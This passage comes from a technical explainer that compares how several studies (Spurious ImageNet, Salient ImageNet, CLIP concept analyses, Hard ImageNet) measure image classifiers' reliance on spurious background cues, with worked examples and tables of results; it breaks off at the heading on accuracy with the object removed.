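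The AUC depends only on the order of the photographs, which helps when comparing networks, because some are more confident than others on nearly every picture. But it doesn't show which label the classifier chooses. Suppose another classifier gives "hummingbird" a probability of 99%, 97% and 95% for the three birds, and 90%, 80% and 70% for the three feeders. Every bird ranks above every feeder, so the AUC is 1. Yet the classifier labels all three feeders "hummingbird", since no other label can have more than 30%. Its false-positive rate, the share of photographs without the object that it labels as the object, is 100%.

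### The scores from 2023

Neuhaus and colleagues scored more than 70 networks. The table shows some of them, with the score before and after SpuFix, which subtracts the known cues' contribution from the logit. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the other three designs are vision transformers. "21k, then 1k" means a network first learned the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k and was then trained further (fine-tuned) on ImageNet-1k. The networks with 21,000 classes have no accuracy figure because ImageNet-21k has no standard test set.

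| Network (2023 results) | Training data | Accuracy | mAUC | mAUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1k | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | 1k | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | 1k | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1k | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21k | – | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 1k | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
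| ViT-B | 21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-B | 21k | – | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Swin-L | 21k, then 1k | 87.1% | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| Swin-L | 21k | – | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| BEiTv2-L | 21k, then 1k | 88.4% | 0.921 | 0.925 |
| BEiTv2-L | 21k | – | 0.951 | 0.951 |

BEiTv2-L with 21,000 classes has the highest score, 0.951. VOLO-D5, a transformer, has the highest score among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, 0.882.

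For a class with an AUC near 0.85, computed from sets of 50 and 75 photographs, the sampling error is about 0.04 by a standard formula. For the mean of 100 classes, it is roughly 0.004. Differences of a few thousandths between networks therefore mean little, but most of the differences discussed below are far larger. The formula doesn't account for the bias from choosing photographs that had already fooled some classifiers.

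The robust ResNet-50 has the lowest mean AUC, and its AUC is well below 0.5 for some classes. For "flagpole", where the cue is a US flag, it is 0.279, so a flag with no pole gets a higher "flagpole" probability than a test photograph of a flagpole in about 72% of pairs. SpuFix raises this AUC to 0.819. It also raises the AUC for "bookshop", where the cue is a storefront, from 0.332 to 0.932, and for "Band Aid" from 0.246 to 0.778. SpuFix improves the score in 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 in 49 of them. Other networks usually gain only about 0.01 or less because they get a transferred version of the correction.

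There appear to be no published spurious AUCs for classifiers released in 2025 or 2026. In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues tested newer vision-language models, including GPT-4o-mini, on the same 100 classes. They measured how much the rate of correct or false detections changes with the cue, which cannot be converted into a spurious AUC. The table therefore shows the state of classifiers in 2023, and extrapolating its upward trend to current models would be risky.

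### Why a label for the cue helps

Bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus all have their own class in ImageNet-21k. Neuhaus and colleagues expected that these things would then stop being cues for "hummingbird", "flagpole" and "koala", and the scores partly bear this out. The reason lies in how a classifier learns. For each training photograph it pays a penalty of $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The slope of that penalty with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

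$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial f_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

For a wrong class, the slope is the probability the classifier gives it. Suppose a network gives a photograph of an empty bird feeder a "hummingbird" probability of 60%. If the photograph is in the training set under the label "bird feeder", the slope is 0.6, and training pushes the "hummingbird" logit down on similar pictures. This correction never happens when the network is trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

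The extra label also matters when the classifier makes a prediction. In the earlier example, an empty feeder had a "hummingbird" logit of 8 and logits of 0 for the other 999 classes, which gave "hummingbird" a probability of 75%. Adding a "bird feeder" class with a logit of 10 lowers that probability to 11%. The feeder still raises the "hummingbird" logit just as much, but "bird feeder", the better answer, now takes most of the probability.

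Fine-tuning roughly separates these two effects, because the fine-tuned network again has only 1,000 classes and can no longer assign the label "bird feeder". ConvNeXt-L scores 0.803 with ImageNet-1k alone, 0.943 with the large label set, and 0.910 after fine-tuning. About three quarters of the gain remains without the extra labels, so most of it must come from what the network learned. The ViT-B figures support the same conclusion but are a little less certain, because the appendix lists the ViT-B with 21,000 classes as a variant that cuts the image into smaller patches.

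The size of ConvNeXt-L's gain from pre-training may partly reflect how the photographs were selected. The smaller ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet-1k alone, was one of the four classifiers used to select them, and the two models probably make some of the same mistakes. ViT-B did not have this disadvantage, and it gained 0.067, compared with 0.107 for ConvNeXt-L.

The gain could also come from ImageNet-21k having more photographs than ImageNet-1k, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough. A ResNet-50 that also trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, almost the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.851. But EfficientNet-B5, another convolutional network, rose from 0.829 to 0.924 through self-training on 300 million extra photographs. That was the highest score of any network with 1,000 classes. In self-training, an existing classifier labels the new photographs with the classes it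 already has. The network therefore improved without a label for feeders, so labeling the cue isn't the only remedy.

Neuhaus and colleagues report that networks with the full label set still have a low AUC for "flagpole", even though ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags and flagpoles. After fine-tuning, "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" remain difficult, and the AUC of a class can be as low as 0.5. The mean AUC (mAUC) easily hides such low scores. If ten classes had an AUC of 0.5 and the other ninety had 0.963, the mAUC would be 0.917, the same as for the fine-tuned ViT-B.

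### Results that break the trend

Neuhaus and colleagues report that, overall, more accurate networks tend to score higher. Among the 23 ordinary networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, the correlation between accuracy and mAUC in their table is modest, at about 0.47, so accuracy accounts for a little over a fifth of the variance in mAUC.

ResNet-101 is the clearest exception. It is deeper and slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, but it scores 0.748 while ResNet-50 scores 0.851. Pre-training makes about as large a difference for ConvNeXt-L. The table doesn't show how each network was trained, so the training recipe could explain the gap as easily as the depth.

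Ten designs appear in the table both with and without pre-training on ImageNet-21k, each with 1,000 output classes. Nine score higher with pre-training, by 0.032 to 0.107. The tenth, a small transformer called DeiT3-S, drops slightly, from 0.851 to 0.845.

The paper's text lists the Swin transformers among the designs whose mAUC falls during fine-tuning, but in its table their mAUC rises, from 0.808 to 0.877 for Swin-B and from 0.820 to 0.898 for Swin-L. It falls for the other twelve networks with scores from both before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Swin scores look normal, but the two scores with 21,000 classes are lower than those of every other 21,000-class network by almost 0.09 or more. An error in matching Swin's 21,000 outputs to the 100 classes would produce this pattern, but so would a real peculiarity of the design. It seems best to draw no conclusion from these two rows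 until someone repeats the measurement.

### Quill and puck

The classes "quill" and "puck" show how much a spurious AUC can leave out. The cue for "quill" is handwritten text. ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned, has a high AUC of 0.93 for this class, but it labels most of the cue-only photographs "quill" even though they contain no quill. The paper gives the share as 71% in its text and 76% in a caption. The figure above that caption lists the three most probable labels for each of the 75 photographs, and "quill" comes first for 62 of them, or 83%.

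The printed probabilities also show how this is compatible with an AUC of 0.93. Half of the cue-only photographs get a "quill" probability of 44% or more, but only five get more than 86%. If every real quill got exactly 86%, it would outrank 70 of the 75 cue-only photographs, giving an AUC of 0.93. The network treats a quill as stronger evidence than handwriting, but it still predicts "quill" from handwriting when the photograph has no stronger evidence for another class.

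MaungMaung and colleagues published false-positive rates for six classes, which vary far more than one would guess from a mean score. All four of their classifiers labelled 95% to 100% of the flag pictures "flagpole". The rates for "hummingbird" ran from 33% for the vision transformer to 93% for the robust ResNet-50. The transformer was a ViT-B trained with the same augmentation method as the ViT-B in the table above, which has an mAUC of 0.850 or 0.917, depending on pre-training. It still labelled 83% of the graffiti pictures "freight car".

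"Puck" is a more extreme case, with an AUC of 0.69. The cue-only photographs show ice hockey players and the edge of the rink, and the classifier labels all of them "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the puck, since a puck is tiny in most photographs and sometimes invisible.

That conclusion is plausible, but an AUC of 0.69 can't establish it. The real puck photographs still score higher than the cue-only ones in more than two thirds of the pairs, perhaps because the puck itself raises the score or because they show hockey more clearly. Neuhaus and colleagues also mention that the puck is often missing from the test photographs after cropping, so some of the pictures that should show the object contain only the cue. If half of them lacked a puck and otherwise resembled the cue-only photographs, even a perfect puck detector would have an AUC of only about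 0.75. The false-positive rate of 100% is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the test photographs.

### When none of the labels fits

Since ImageNet-1k has no label for an empty feeder, one might object that "hummingbird" isn't an error at all but the nearest available answer.

The objection applies more to the false-positive rate than to the AUC. A false positive only requires the class to come first, which can happen at a low probability if all the other classes are lower. In one of the handwriting photographs, "quill" came first with 15%, ahead of "paper towel" with 9%. Half of the 62 "quill" answers had a probability below 50%. Some of these do look like cases where "quill" came first only because no class fit the photograph well.

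Few of the robust ResNet-50's errors were guesses in this sense. In 18 of its 21 errors on the photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected without a filter, it gave the absent object a probability of at least 81%. It gave "hummingbird" a probability of 89% to 100% for the six feeders it labelled that way, and 2% or less for the other four. A classifier that has to choose a label can still give that label a low probability. A user who discards all answers below 80% would still receive these 18 errors.

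In other pictures a correct label was available, so a missing label can't explain the errors. The bee on the feeder is one example, and *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) adds more. It uses generated images that clearly show one ImageNet-1k class together with an object that has no class of its own. In the paper's examples, the classifier predicts a class that isn't in the picture instead of the one that is. The generated style was not the cause, because accuracy on generated images without the added object was about the same as on ordinary photographs of these classes. These failures are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

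The AUC avoids part of the difficulty because it only compares probabilities, regardless of whether the answer is right, but this means it can give a higher score for some mistakes. MaungMaung and colleagues found that another classifier labelled some of the "hummingbird" photographs "sulphur butterfly". If that classifier was responding to the flowers, it made the same kind of mistake with a different class, and this would raise its spurious AUC for "hummingbird".

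Whether "puck" is a mistake for a hockey game also depends on how one interprets the label. If most training photographs with that label show a game in which the puck is barely visible, then the label in effect means "ice hockey", and the classifier has learned it correctly. The classifier is still faulty for someone who wants to find pucks, but someone who wants to sort sports photographs may never notice.

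### When the classifier barely recognises the object

A spurious AUC can also be low because the classifier is bad at recognising the object. Suppose it gives three photos of hummingbirds a "hummingbird" probability of 40%, 3% and 2%, and three photos of empty feeders 5%, 4% and 1%. The first bird scores higher than all three feeders, and the other two birds each score higher than only one. The AUC is therefore 5/9, or 0.56, which looks like heavy reliance on feeders. But if the classifier also gives a teapot, a street and a dog 5%, 4% and 1%, the feeders have no effect, and the AUC is low because the classifier fails to recognise two of the three birds.

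Spurious ImageNet can't rule this out, because it has no photographs that lack both the object and the cue. The worry is greatest for the robust ResNet-50, which misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary test photographs. ImageNet also has pairs of classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A classifier may split its probability between the two, so even a clear photograph gets a low probability for both. Neuhaus and colleagues left such trivial cases aside.

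The SpuFix results answer part of the objection. SpuFix can't make a classifier better at recognising flagpoles, yet it raises the AUC for "flagpole" from 0.279 to 0.819, so the flag component must have caused most of the shortfall. Across all classes, SpuFix closes 36% of the gap between the robust ResNet-50 and a perfect score (0.133 of 0.370). The rest could come from cues that SpuFix misses or only partly removes, or from poor recognition. For ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-1k, SpuFix closes only 8% of the gap, which leaves the cause of most of the shortfall unknown.

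A direct answer needs a second comparison, and Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, supply one for CLIP. CLIP is a family of networks that learn from photographs with captions instead of a fixed list of classes. It turns a photograph into a list of numbers $x$ and a piece of text into another list $t$, and measures how well they match by

$$y(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

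This measure tests for hummingbirds by comparing each photograph only with the word "hummingbird". A photograph of an empty feeder can match every label badly, so the objection about forced choice doesn't apply.

Dreyer and colleagues compute two AUCs for each class name. Their spurious AUC, like the score from Neuhaus and colleagues, compares photographs of the object with misleading photographs. Their valid AUC compares photographs of the object with photographs from all the other ImageNet classes. If the valid AUC is high and the spurious AUC is low, the network recognises the object but the cue misleads it. If both are low, as in the teapot example, the network is just poor at recognising the object.

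Part of their misleading material comes from CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's list of numbers as a mixture of a few components out of 30,000. People can recognise what many of these components represent. The researchers calculated how much each component contributes to the match with a class name. In photographs of other things that matched the name well, they flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for the class. People then reviewed the flagged components by hand.

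This produced 76 cases of words with several meanings, such as "crane", and 78 of compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 21 cases involved writing in the picture that misled the network, and 57 involved spurious correlations. The test material also includes 50 of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 57 include these 50.

The researchers tested several sizes of CLIP, and larger versions did better on both AUCs. They also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image features, using ImageNet labels, and compared these with matching images to class names as text. Spurious correlations misled the linear classifiers more easily. Text matching did much worse when class names were ambiguous or pictures contained writing, which is unsurprising because a linear classifier never sees the class name.

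The paper plots the AUCs and gives exact figures only for the effect of better wording. A fuller description combined with phrases such as "an image of a" raised the spurious AUC by 0.151 (standard error 0.028) for words with several meanings and by 0.117 (0.033) for writing in the picture. For spurious correlations, the change was −0.005 (0.012), so no effect was detectable. A longer description can specify which kind of crane is meant, but it evidently doesn't stop a visual cue from raising CLIP's match score.

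The text and linear classifiers start from the same image numbers, so any difference between them must come from how each one turns those numbers into an answer, which the linear classifier learned from ImageNet. This fits Neuhaus and colleagues' view that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set. Dreyer and colleagues found something similar in a medical test, where a linear classifier on top of a CLIP model for skin images had learned to treat a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they made the images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

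But text matching may have done better partly because of how the test cases were selected. If Dreyer and colleagues used the photographs from Spurious ImageNet for the 50 cues, a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels would share some of the mistakes that led to those photographs being selected, and CLIP's text matching would be less likely to share them. The cases found through CLIP's own components have the opposite bias, because the researchers picked them where text matching went wrong. Separate results for the two sources would show how much selection affects the comparison.

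The valid AUC is also a fairly easy test. Most photographs from other ImageNet classes look nothing like a garden with a feeder, so a network can distinguish them from hummingbird photographs using little information about the bird. Photographs of gardens without feeders would make a stricter comparison than photographs from unrelated classes, such as teapots.

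## Salient ImageNet: adding noise to marked regions

An older kind of test keeps the object in the photograph instead of leaving it out, damages the cue, and counts the photographs the classifier then gets wrong. Singla and Feizi (2021) built *Salient ImageNet*, a dataset for such tests. They add random noise to the part of a photograph that shows the cue, then to the part that shows the object, and compare the losses in accuracy.

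This requires masks for both parts in tens of thousands of photographs. Drawing them by hand would take too long, so the researchers get them from the activity of a neural network.

### Five neurons per class

The network is an adversarially robust ResNet-50, in which each of the 2,048 features is the output of one neuron. For each class $k$, Singla and Feizi rank the neurons by the number of points they add to the logit on average:

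$$\mathrm{IV}_{k,j} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight of neuron $j$ for the class, and $\bar\phi_j$ is its average output over the training photographs that the network assigns to the class. Salient ImageNet keeps the five neurons with the highest values.

For each neuron, five workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then judged whether it responded to part of the main object, to a separate object or to the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, a heatmap for each, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it more. The neuron counts as *core* if the majority chose the main object, and as *spurious* otherwise.

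An earlier version of the question defined a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing the label. Under this definition, workers marked a dog's legs as spurious because people can recognise a dog without seeing them.

The workers also had to explain their answers. They used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the altered copies, only 29 times. The workers therefore based their labels mainly on the heatmaps.

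The study covered 232 classes, which Singla and Feizi chose because two networks did especially well or badly on them. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

### Heatmaps used as masks

A neuron's output is the average of a coarse grid of values, each for a different part of the photograph. In a ResNet-50, the grid has 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Singla and Feizi rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and stretch the grid to the size of the photograph to make a soft mask. They do this for the 65 training photographs in the class that most activate the neuron. The full dataset has 52,521 photographs.

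The method needs less hand annotation because it relies on heatmaps in two steps. Workers label a neuron by looking at its heatmaps, and the experiment then adds noise wherever those heatmaps are bright. If the heatmaps highlight the wrong region, both the label and the test can be wrong.

As a check, workers compared the heatmaps of the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked of the 65 photographs. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. This shows that the masks are consistent, but not how much of the cue they cover or how much of the object they include by accident. One grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a mask can't follow the outline of a bird's head.

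### One photograph, step by step

Let $m$ be the mask, $z$ a set of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. The damaged photograph is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

In an invented example, a photograph shows a drake on a pond, and two spurious neurons respond to the water. At one pixel on the water, their masks have the values 0.9 and 0.3. The method uses the highest mask value at each pixel, here 0.9. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise at that pixel has a standard deviation of $0.25 \times 0.9$, or about 0.23, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At a pixel on the drake's head, where the higher mask value is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.05.

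If the classifier still answers "drake", the photograph counts as correct for the *core accuracy*. The name is easy to misread: core accuracy is what remains when the noise falls on the spurious regions. For a class $k$ it is

$$\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x \in D_k} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x + \sigma(z \odot s)) = k\big]$$

where $D_k$ is the set of the class's photographs that have a spurious mask, $s$ the combined spurious mask, and $h$ the classifier's answer. The overall figure is the average over the classes.

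The *spurious accuracy* is the accuracy when noise is added to the core regions instead. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a drake "mallard decoy" when the noise is on the water, but "drake" when the noise is on the head. The photograph then counts as wrong for the core accuracy and correct for the spurious accuracy. A classifier that relied on the bird would have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy.

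Singla and Feizi considered painting the regions black. But ImageNet classifiers have not trained on photographs with black patches, so an error could come from the unfamiliar patch rather than the loss of the cue. Cameras ordinarily produce noise similar to the kind added here. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise leaves the content recognisable, so an inaccurate mask does less damage.

### The drake and other classes

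An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 95.4% of the drake photographs correctly. The test adds noise to one neuron's region at a time, using 65 photographs per neuron. Noise on the two spurious regions lowered accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 points, or 27 and 30 photographs. Noise on the three core regions lowered it by at most 4.6 points, or 3 photographs.

In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This condition is easy to meet because one pair of neurons is enough. A class can meet it without being as clear a case as the drake, where both spurious regions mattered far more than any core region.

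The regions also receive different amounts of noise, because a larger mask adds more noise in total and backgrounds tend to be large. Singla and Feizi give details for 15 of the 34 classes, and in 14 of them the spurious region received more noise. They therefore repeated the test with stronger noise on the core region, so that the total change to the pixels was about the same. The table shows six of the classes. For the drake, it gives the spurious and core neurons with the largest drops.

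| Class | Points lost: noise on the spurious region | Points lost: noise on the core region | Points lost: core region, total noise matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

Salient ImageNet reports similar trends after matching, but its figures only partly support this. Seven of the 15 classes still show a gap of at least 20 points, and four show a smaller gap. In the other four (bulbul, coucal, house finch and jacamar), noise on the core region now lowers accuracy at least as much as noise on the spurious region.

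Matching the total noise also skews the comparison, because it puts the same amount of noise into a smaller area, so each pixel of the bird is altered more than each pixel of the background was. Since neither comparison is clearly the right one, the safest examples are classes such as the drake and the wok, which show the same pattern with and without matching.

Over all classes, the accuracy of four ordinary networks (two ResNets and two EfficientNets) fell by similar amounts whether the noise was on spurious or core regions, at every strength tested. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. Results for individual classes varied widely. The network in their example recognised every noise-free image of the "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" classes, but with very strong noise on the spurious regions ($\sigma = 2$), its accuracy was about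 40% for the arch and almost zero for the ostrich.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, found three problems with this overall comparison. The two accuracies are measured on different photographs and partly on different classes. Masks for spurious neurons are less consistent than masks for core neurons. The two kinds of mask can also overlap, so noise meant for the background may fall on the object too. Overlap alone would make the two drops in accuracy more alike, so the result is weak evidence that networks treat object and background equally.

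### What a drop in accuracy can mean

The objection to black patches also applies to noise, though less strongly. An ordinary classifier's training photographs rarely show a sharp bird on a grainy pond, and the classifier may treat the grain as the texture of something else. Its answer then changes because the noise adds evidence for another class, even if the water was never evidence for "drake". Noise can also raise accuracy, as it did by 9.2 points when Singla and Feizi added it to a core region of "projectile" photographs.

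A control would separate these effects. One could add the same amount of noise to a background of the same size that lacks the cue, such as the grass behind a drake, and see whether accuracy falls as much.

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on photographs, adding noise outside the core region in some of the batches. Core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 59.2% on average, and to 63.9% when they also penalised sensitivity to pixels outside the core region. These networks may rely less on the background, or they may have become robust to noise in it. The test uses the same noise as the training, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

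The masks are a second source of doubt. In one example, a spurious mask centred on the background also covers much of the object. Adding noise there would lower the accuracy of a classifier that used only the object, and the test would wrongly attribute the drop to the background. If a mask misses half of a cue, the classifier can still use that half, so the test understates its reliance on the cue. Hand-drawn masks reduce both errors.

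Even with perfect masks and harmless noise, a drop in accuracy shows only that the model needs the cue. A cue can be enough to produce a label even if adding noise to it causes no drop. "Gondola" may be an example. Singla and Feizi list two spurious neurons for this class, and adding noise to their regions lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.5 and 6.2 points. Yet Neuhaus and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified eight of ten canal scenes with no gondola as "gondola". The two results come from different networks, and the neurons may respond to something other than the buildings and canal, so the example is suggestive at best.

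The ordinary ResNet-50 evidently has trouble recognizing a drake when noise is added to the water, but this doesn't show what it would predict for an empty pond. Neuhaus and colleagues note the same limitation in the whole approach, which leaves it unclear whether any of its spurious features triggers the class by itself.

Singla and colleagues came closer to testing this with an analysis without noise. For each class, they compared photographs that the robust network wrongly assigned to the class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 of 324 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less. In one such photograph, the network labelled a fireboat "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky. The pattern was reversed in 17 classes, and in the rest the activations of the two kinds of neuron did not differ in opposite directions. Because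 the comparison uses averages, it can't prove that the cue caused any particular error, but it suggests that some of these cues are sufficient in real photographs.

They also warn against removing every such feature. In a photograph of a matchstick that lay mostly outside the frame, the flame led the network to the right answer.

### Forty-two networks

For their larger comparison, Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. The workers labeled 630 of the 5,000 neurons as spurious, across 357 classes. At ten cents per answer and five answers per neuron, the labels cost about $2,500 in wages, excluding the heatmap checks. In those checks, 96.5% of the core neurons passed, but only 86.8% of the spurious ones did.

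Because the spurious masks were less reliable, the researchers stopped using them to compute the two accuracies. They widened each core mask by about 30 pixels on every side and treated everything outside it as the spurious region. Both accuracies now come from the same photographs, and the two regions overlap little. But the test now measures how much the classifier depends on everything outside the marked parts of the object, rather than on a particular cue such as water or a feeder. The spurious region may also include parts of the object that no core neuron marked.

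A network that tolerates noise well will lose little accuracy anywhere, whatever it relies on. To allow for this, they use a measure called *relative core sensitivity* (RCS). With $\bar a$ as the average of the two accuracies, it is

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} - \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average. ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, so its average is 71%. The largest possible gap is then 58 points, with a core accuracy of 100% and a spurious accuracy of 42%. The actual gap is 27 points, so the RCS is 0.46. A higher RCS means the object matters more relative to its surroundings.

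On this measure, networks built on transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Two CLIP transformers that chose a class by comparing the photograph with text had the lowest scores, 0.14 and 0.12. The table gives the results for six networks. Its last column shows a variant of the RCS that counts only the errors caused by noise. This variant is the difference between the losses from the two kinds of noise, divided by their sum.

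| Network (2022 results) | Accuracy without noise | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object | RCS | Added errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Robust ResNet-50, strong version | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 93.6% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 0.22 | 0.81 |
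| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 | 0.42 |

Noise outside the object lowers the accuracy of Swin-S by half a point and that of ResNet-50 by almost eight, yet Swin-S has the lower RCS because of the score's denominator. When the average accuracy is above one half, the denominator equals the sum of the two error rates, which include mistakes the network makes without any noise. For a network that noise hardly affects, such mistakes make up most of the sum and push the score towards zero. RCS was meant to remove the influence of noise tolerance, but here it gives the more tolerant network a lower score.

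When these mistakes are excluded, Swin-S and the strongly robust ResNet-50 both move ahead of the ordinary ResNet-50. The findings about transformers and adversarial training therefore depend on how one corrects for noise tolerance. The finding about adversarial training also depends on how strong the training is, since the mildly robust versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had a slightly higher RCS than the ordinary ones. Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear difference between the spurious AUCs of transformers and convolutional networks.

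The result for CLIP is better supported, because its transformer ranks last of the six on both measures. Singla and colleagues suspect that comparing images with text adds a further weakness. But Dreyer and colleagues found that spurious correlations misled linear classifiers on CLIP's image features more easily than they misled text matching, which counts against this explanation.

The training and test parts of the extended dataset come from ImageNet-1k's training set and together have the same number of photographs, 1,281,167. All the networks except CLIP had therefore been trained on the "test" photographs with their correct labels. Some may have memorised details of the backgrounds, and their accuracy without noise is higher than it would be on new photographs.

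Singla and colleagues call for more experiments before drawing firm conclusions about the cause. They suggest that transformers may lack a useful built-in bias, or that the heavy image alterations used to train many of them may be responsible. Transformers and ResNets that were first trained without labels scored about the same, so the design alone is an unlikely explanation.

### Single neurons and neural PCA

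Neural PCA, which Neuhaus and colleagues used to find their cues, starts from the same weighted features but finds mixtures of neurons that vary within a class. Singla and Feizi select the single neurons that contribute most on average, which favours features that most photographs share over those that only some show. Suppose one neuron adds 2 points to the "hummingbird" logit in the 15% of photographs that show a feeder and nothing in the others. Its average contribution is 0.3 points, so it ranks below a neuron that adds 0.5 points for the wings in every photograph. PCA favours the feeder neuron because its contribution varies between photographs, while the wing neuron's does not.

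The top neurons can also repeat one another. For "badger", three of the five have the same five top photographs. Neural PCA reduces this repetition because its components must be at right angles to each other, but two of its components for "lumbermill" still largely show the same tree trunks.

To compare the two methods directly, Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used. For "hummingbird", the top five components included the feeder, while the top five neurons showed similar groups of photographs and no feeder. The spurious AUCs confirm that this network relies on the cues for "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". The neuron method had found none of these cues.

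Neuhaus and colleagues report that the neuron method finds no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. This looks wrong for at least one of them, "bullet train", because Singla and Feizi's appendix shows a spurious neuron for that class. For the other 54 classes, the neuron method and neural PCA may have found different cues. The count also favours neural PCA, because the dataset includes only classes for which neural PCA found a cue.

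Overall, however, the neuron list is longer, with 630 spurious neurons in 357 classes against 322 components in 233 classes. At least 124 classes therefore have a cue on the neuron list and none on the PCA list. Part of the difference comes from the labelling rules. A neuron counts as spurious if three of five crowd workers label it that way, mostly from a heatmap. A component counts only if two researchers agree and the image synthesised from grey shows mainly the cue.

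The class "groom" shows how unstable a majority vote can be. Four of its top neurons respond to nearly the same thing, yet the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of the four votes were 3 to 2. If the vote had to be unanimous, none of the four would count as spurious, but neural PCA found three other cues for "groom" in the same network: the bride, the ceiling with its lights, and trees.

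The two rules also have different aims. Singla and Feizi wanted to find any spurious feature, while Neuhaus and colleagues wanted to find only harmful ones. A cue that appears only on the neuron list may therefore be real but unable to trigger the class alone. Checking this for the 124 or more classes would require photographs that show each class's cue without the class object.

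## Hard ImageNet: removing the object by hand-drawn masks

Adding noise to a cue can show whether a classifier needs it. To test whether the cue is sufficient, one can delete the object from the same photograph and see whether the classifier still names the object. The edited picture belongs to the "cue alone" group, like a photograph of an empty feeder. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) ran this test on 15 ImageNet classes in *Hard ImageNet*, using object outlines that crowd workers drew by hand.

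### Fifteen classes and 22,847 outlines

The 15 classes are those without object masks in Salient ImageNet, because the workers had judged all five top neurons for each class to be spurious. They are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel.

The list depends on one robust ResNet-50 and on the votes about its neurons. The researchers don't claim that these are the strongest cues in ImageNet. Some votes are debatable. For example, one of the five "patio" neurons responded to patio chairs, which many people would count as part of a patio.

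To qualify, workers had to outline one photograph from each class and match the reference outlines with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.65. IoU is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. Workers averaged an IoU of 0.76 on hidden checks during the work. The dataset has 19,097 training photographs with one outline each and 750 validation photographs with five each. A majority vote at each pixel combines the five outlines into one mask.

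Workers earned 20 cents per outline, or roughly $12 to $16 an hour. At that rate, the outlines cost about $4,600, not counting bonuses, checks and repeated work, compared with about $2,500 for Salient ImageNet's neuron labels. Someone who only wants to test a classifier needs just the validation outlines, which cost $750, or $50 per class.

### Accuracy with the object gone

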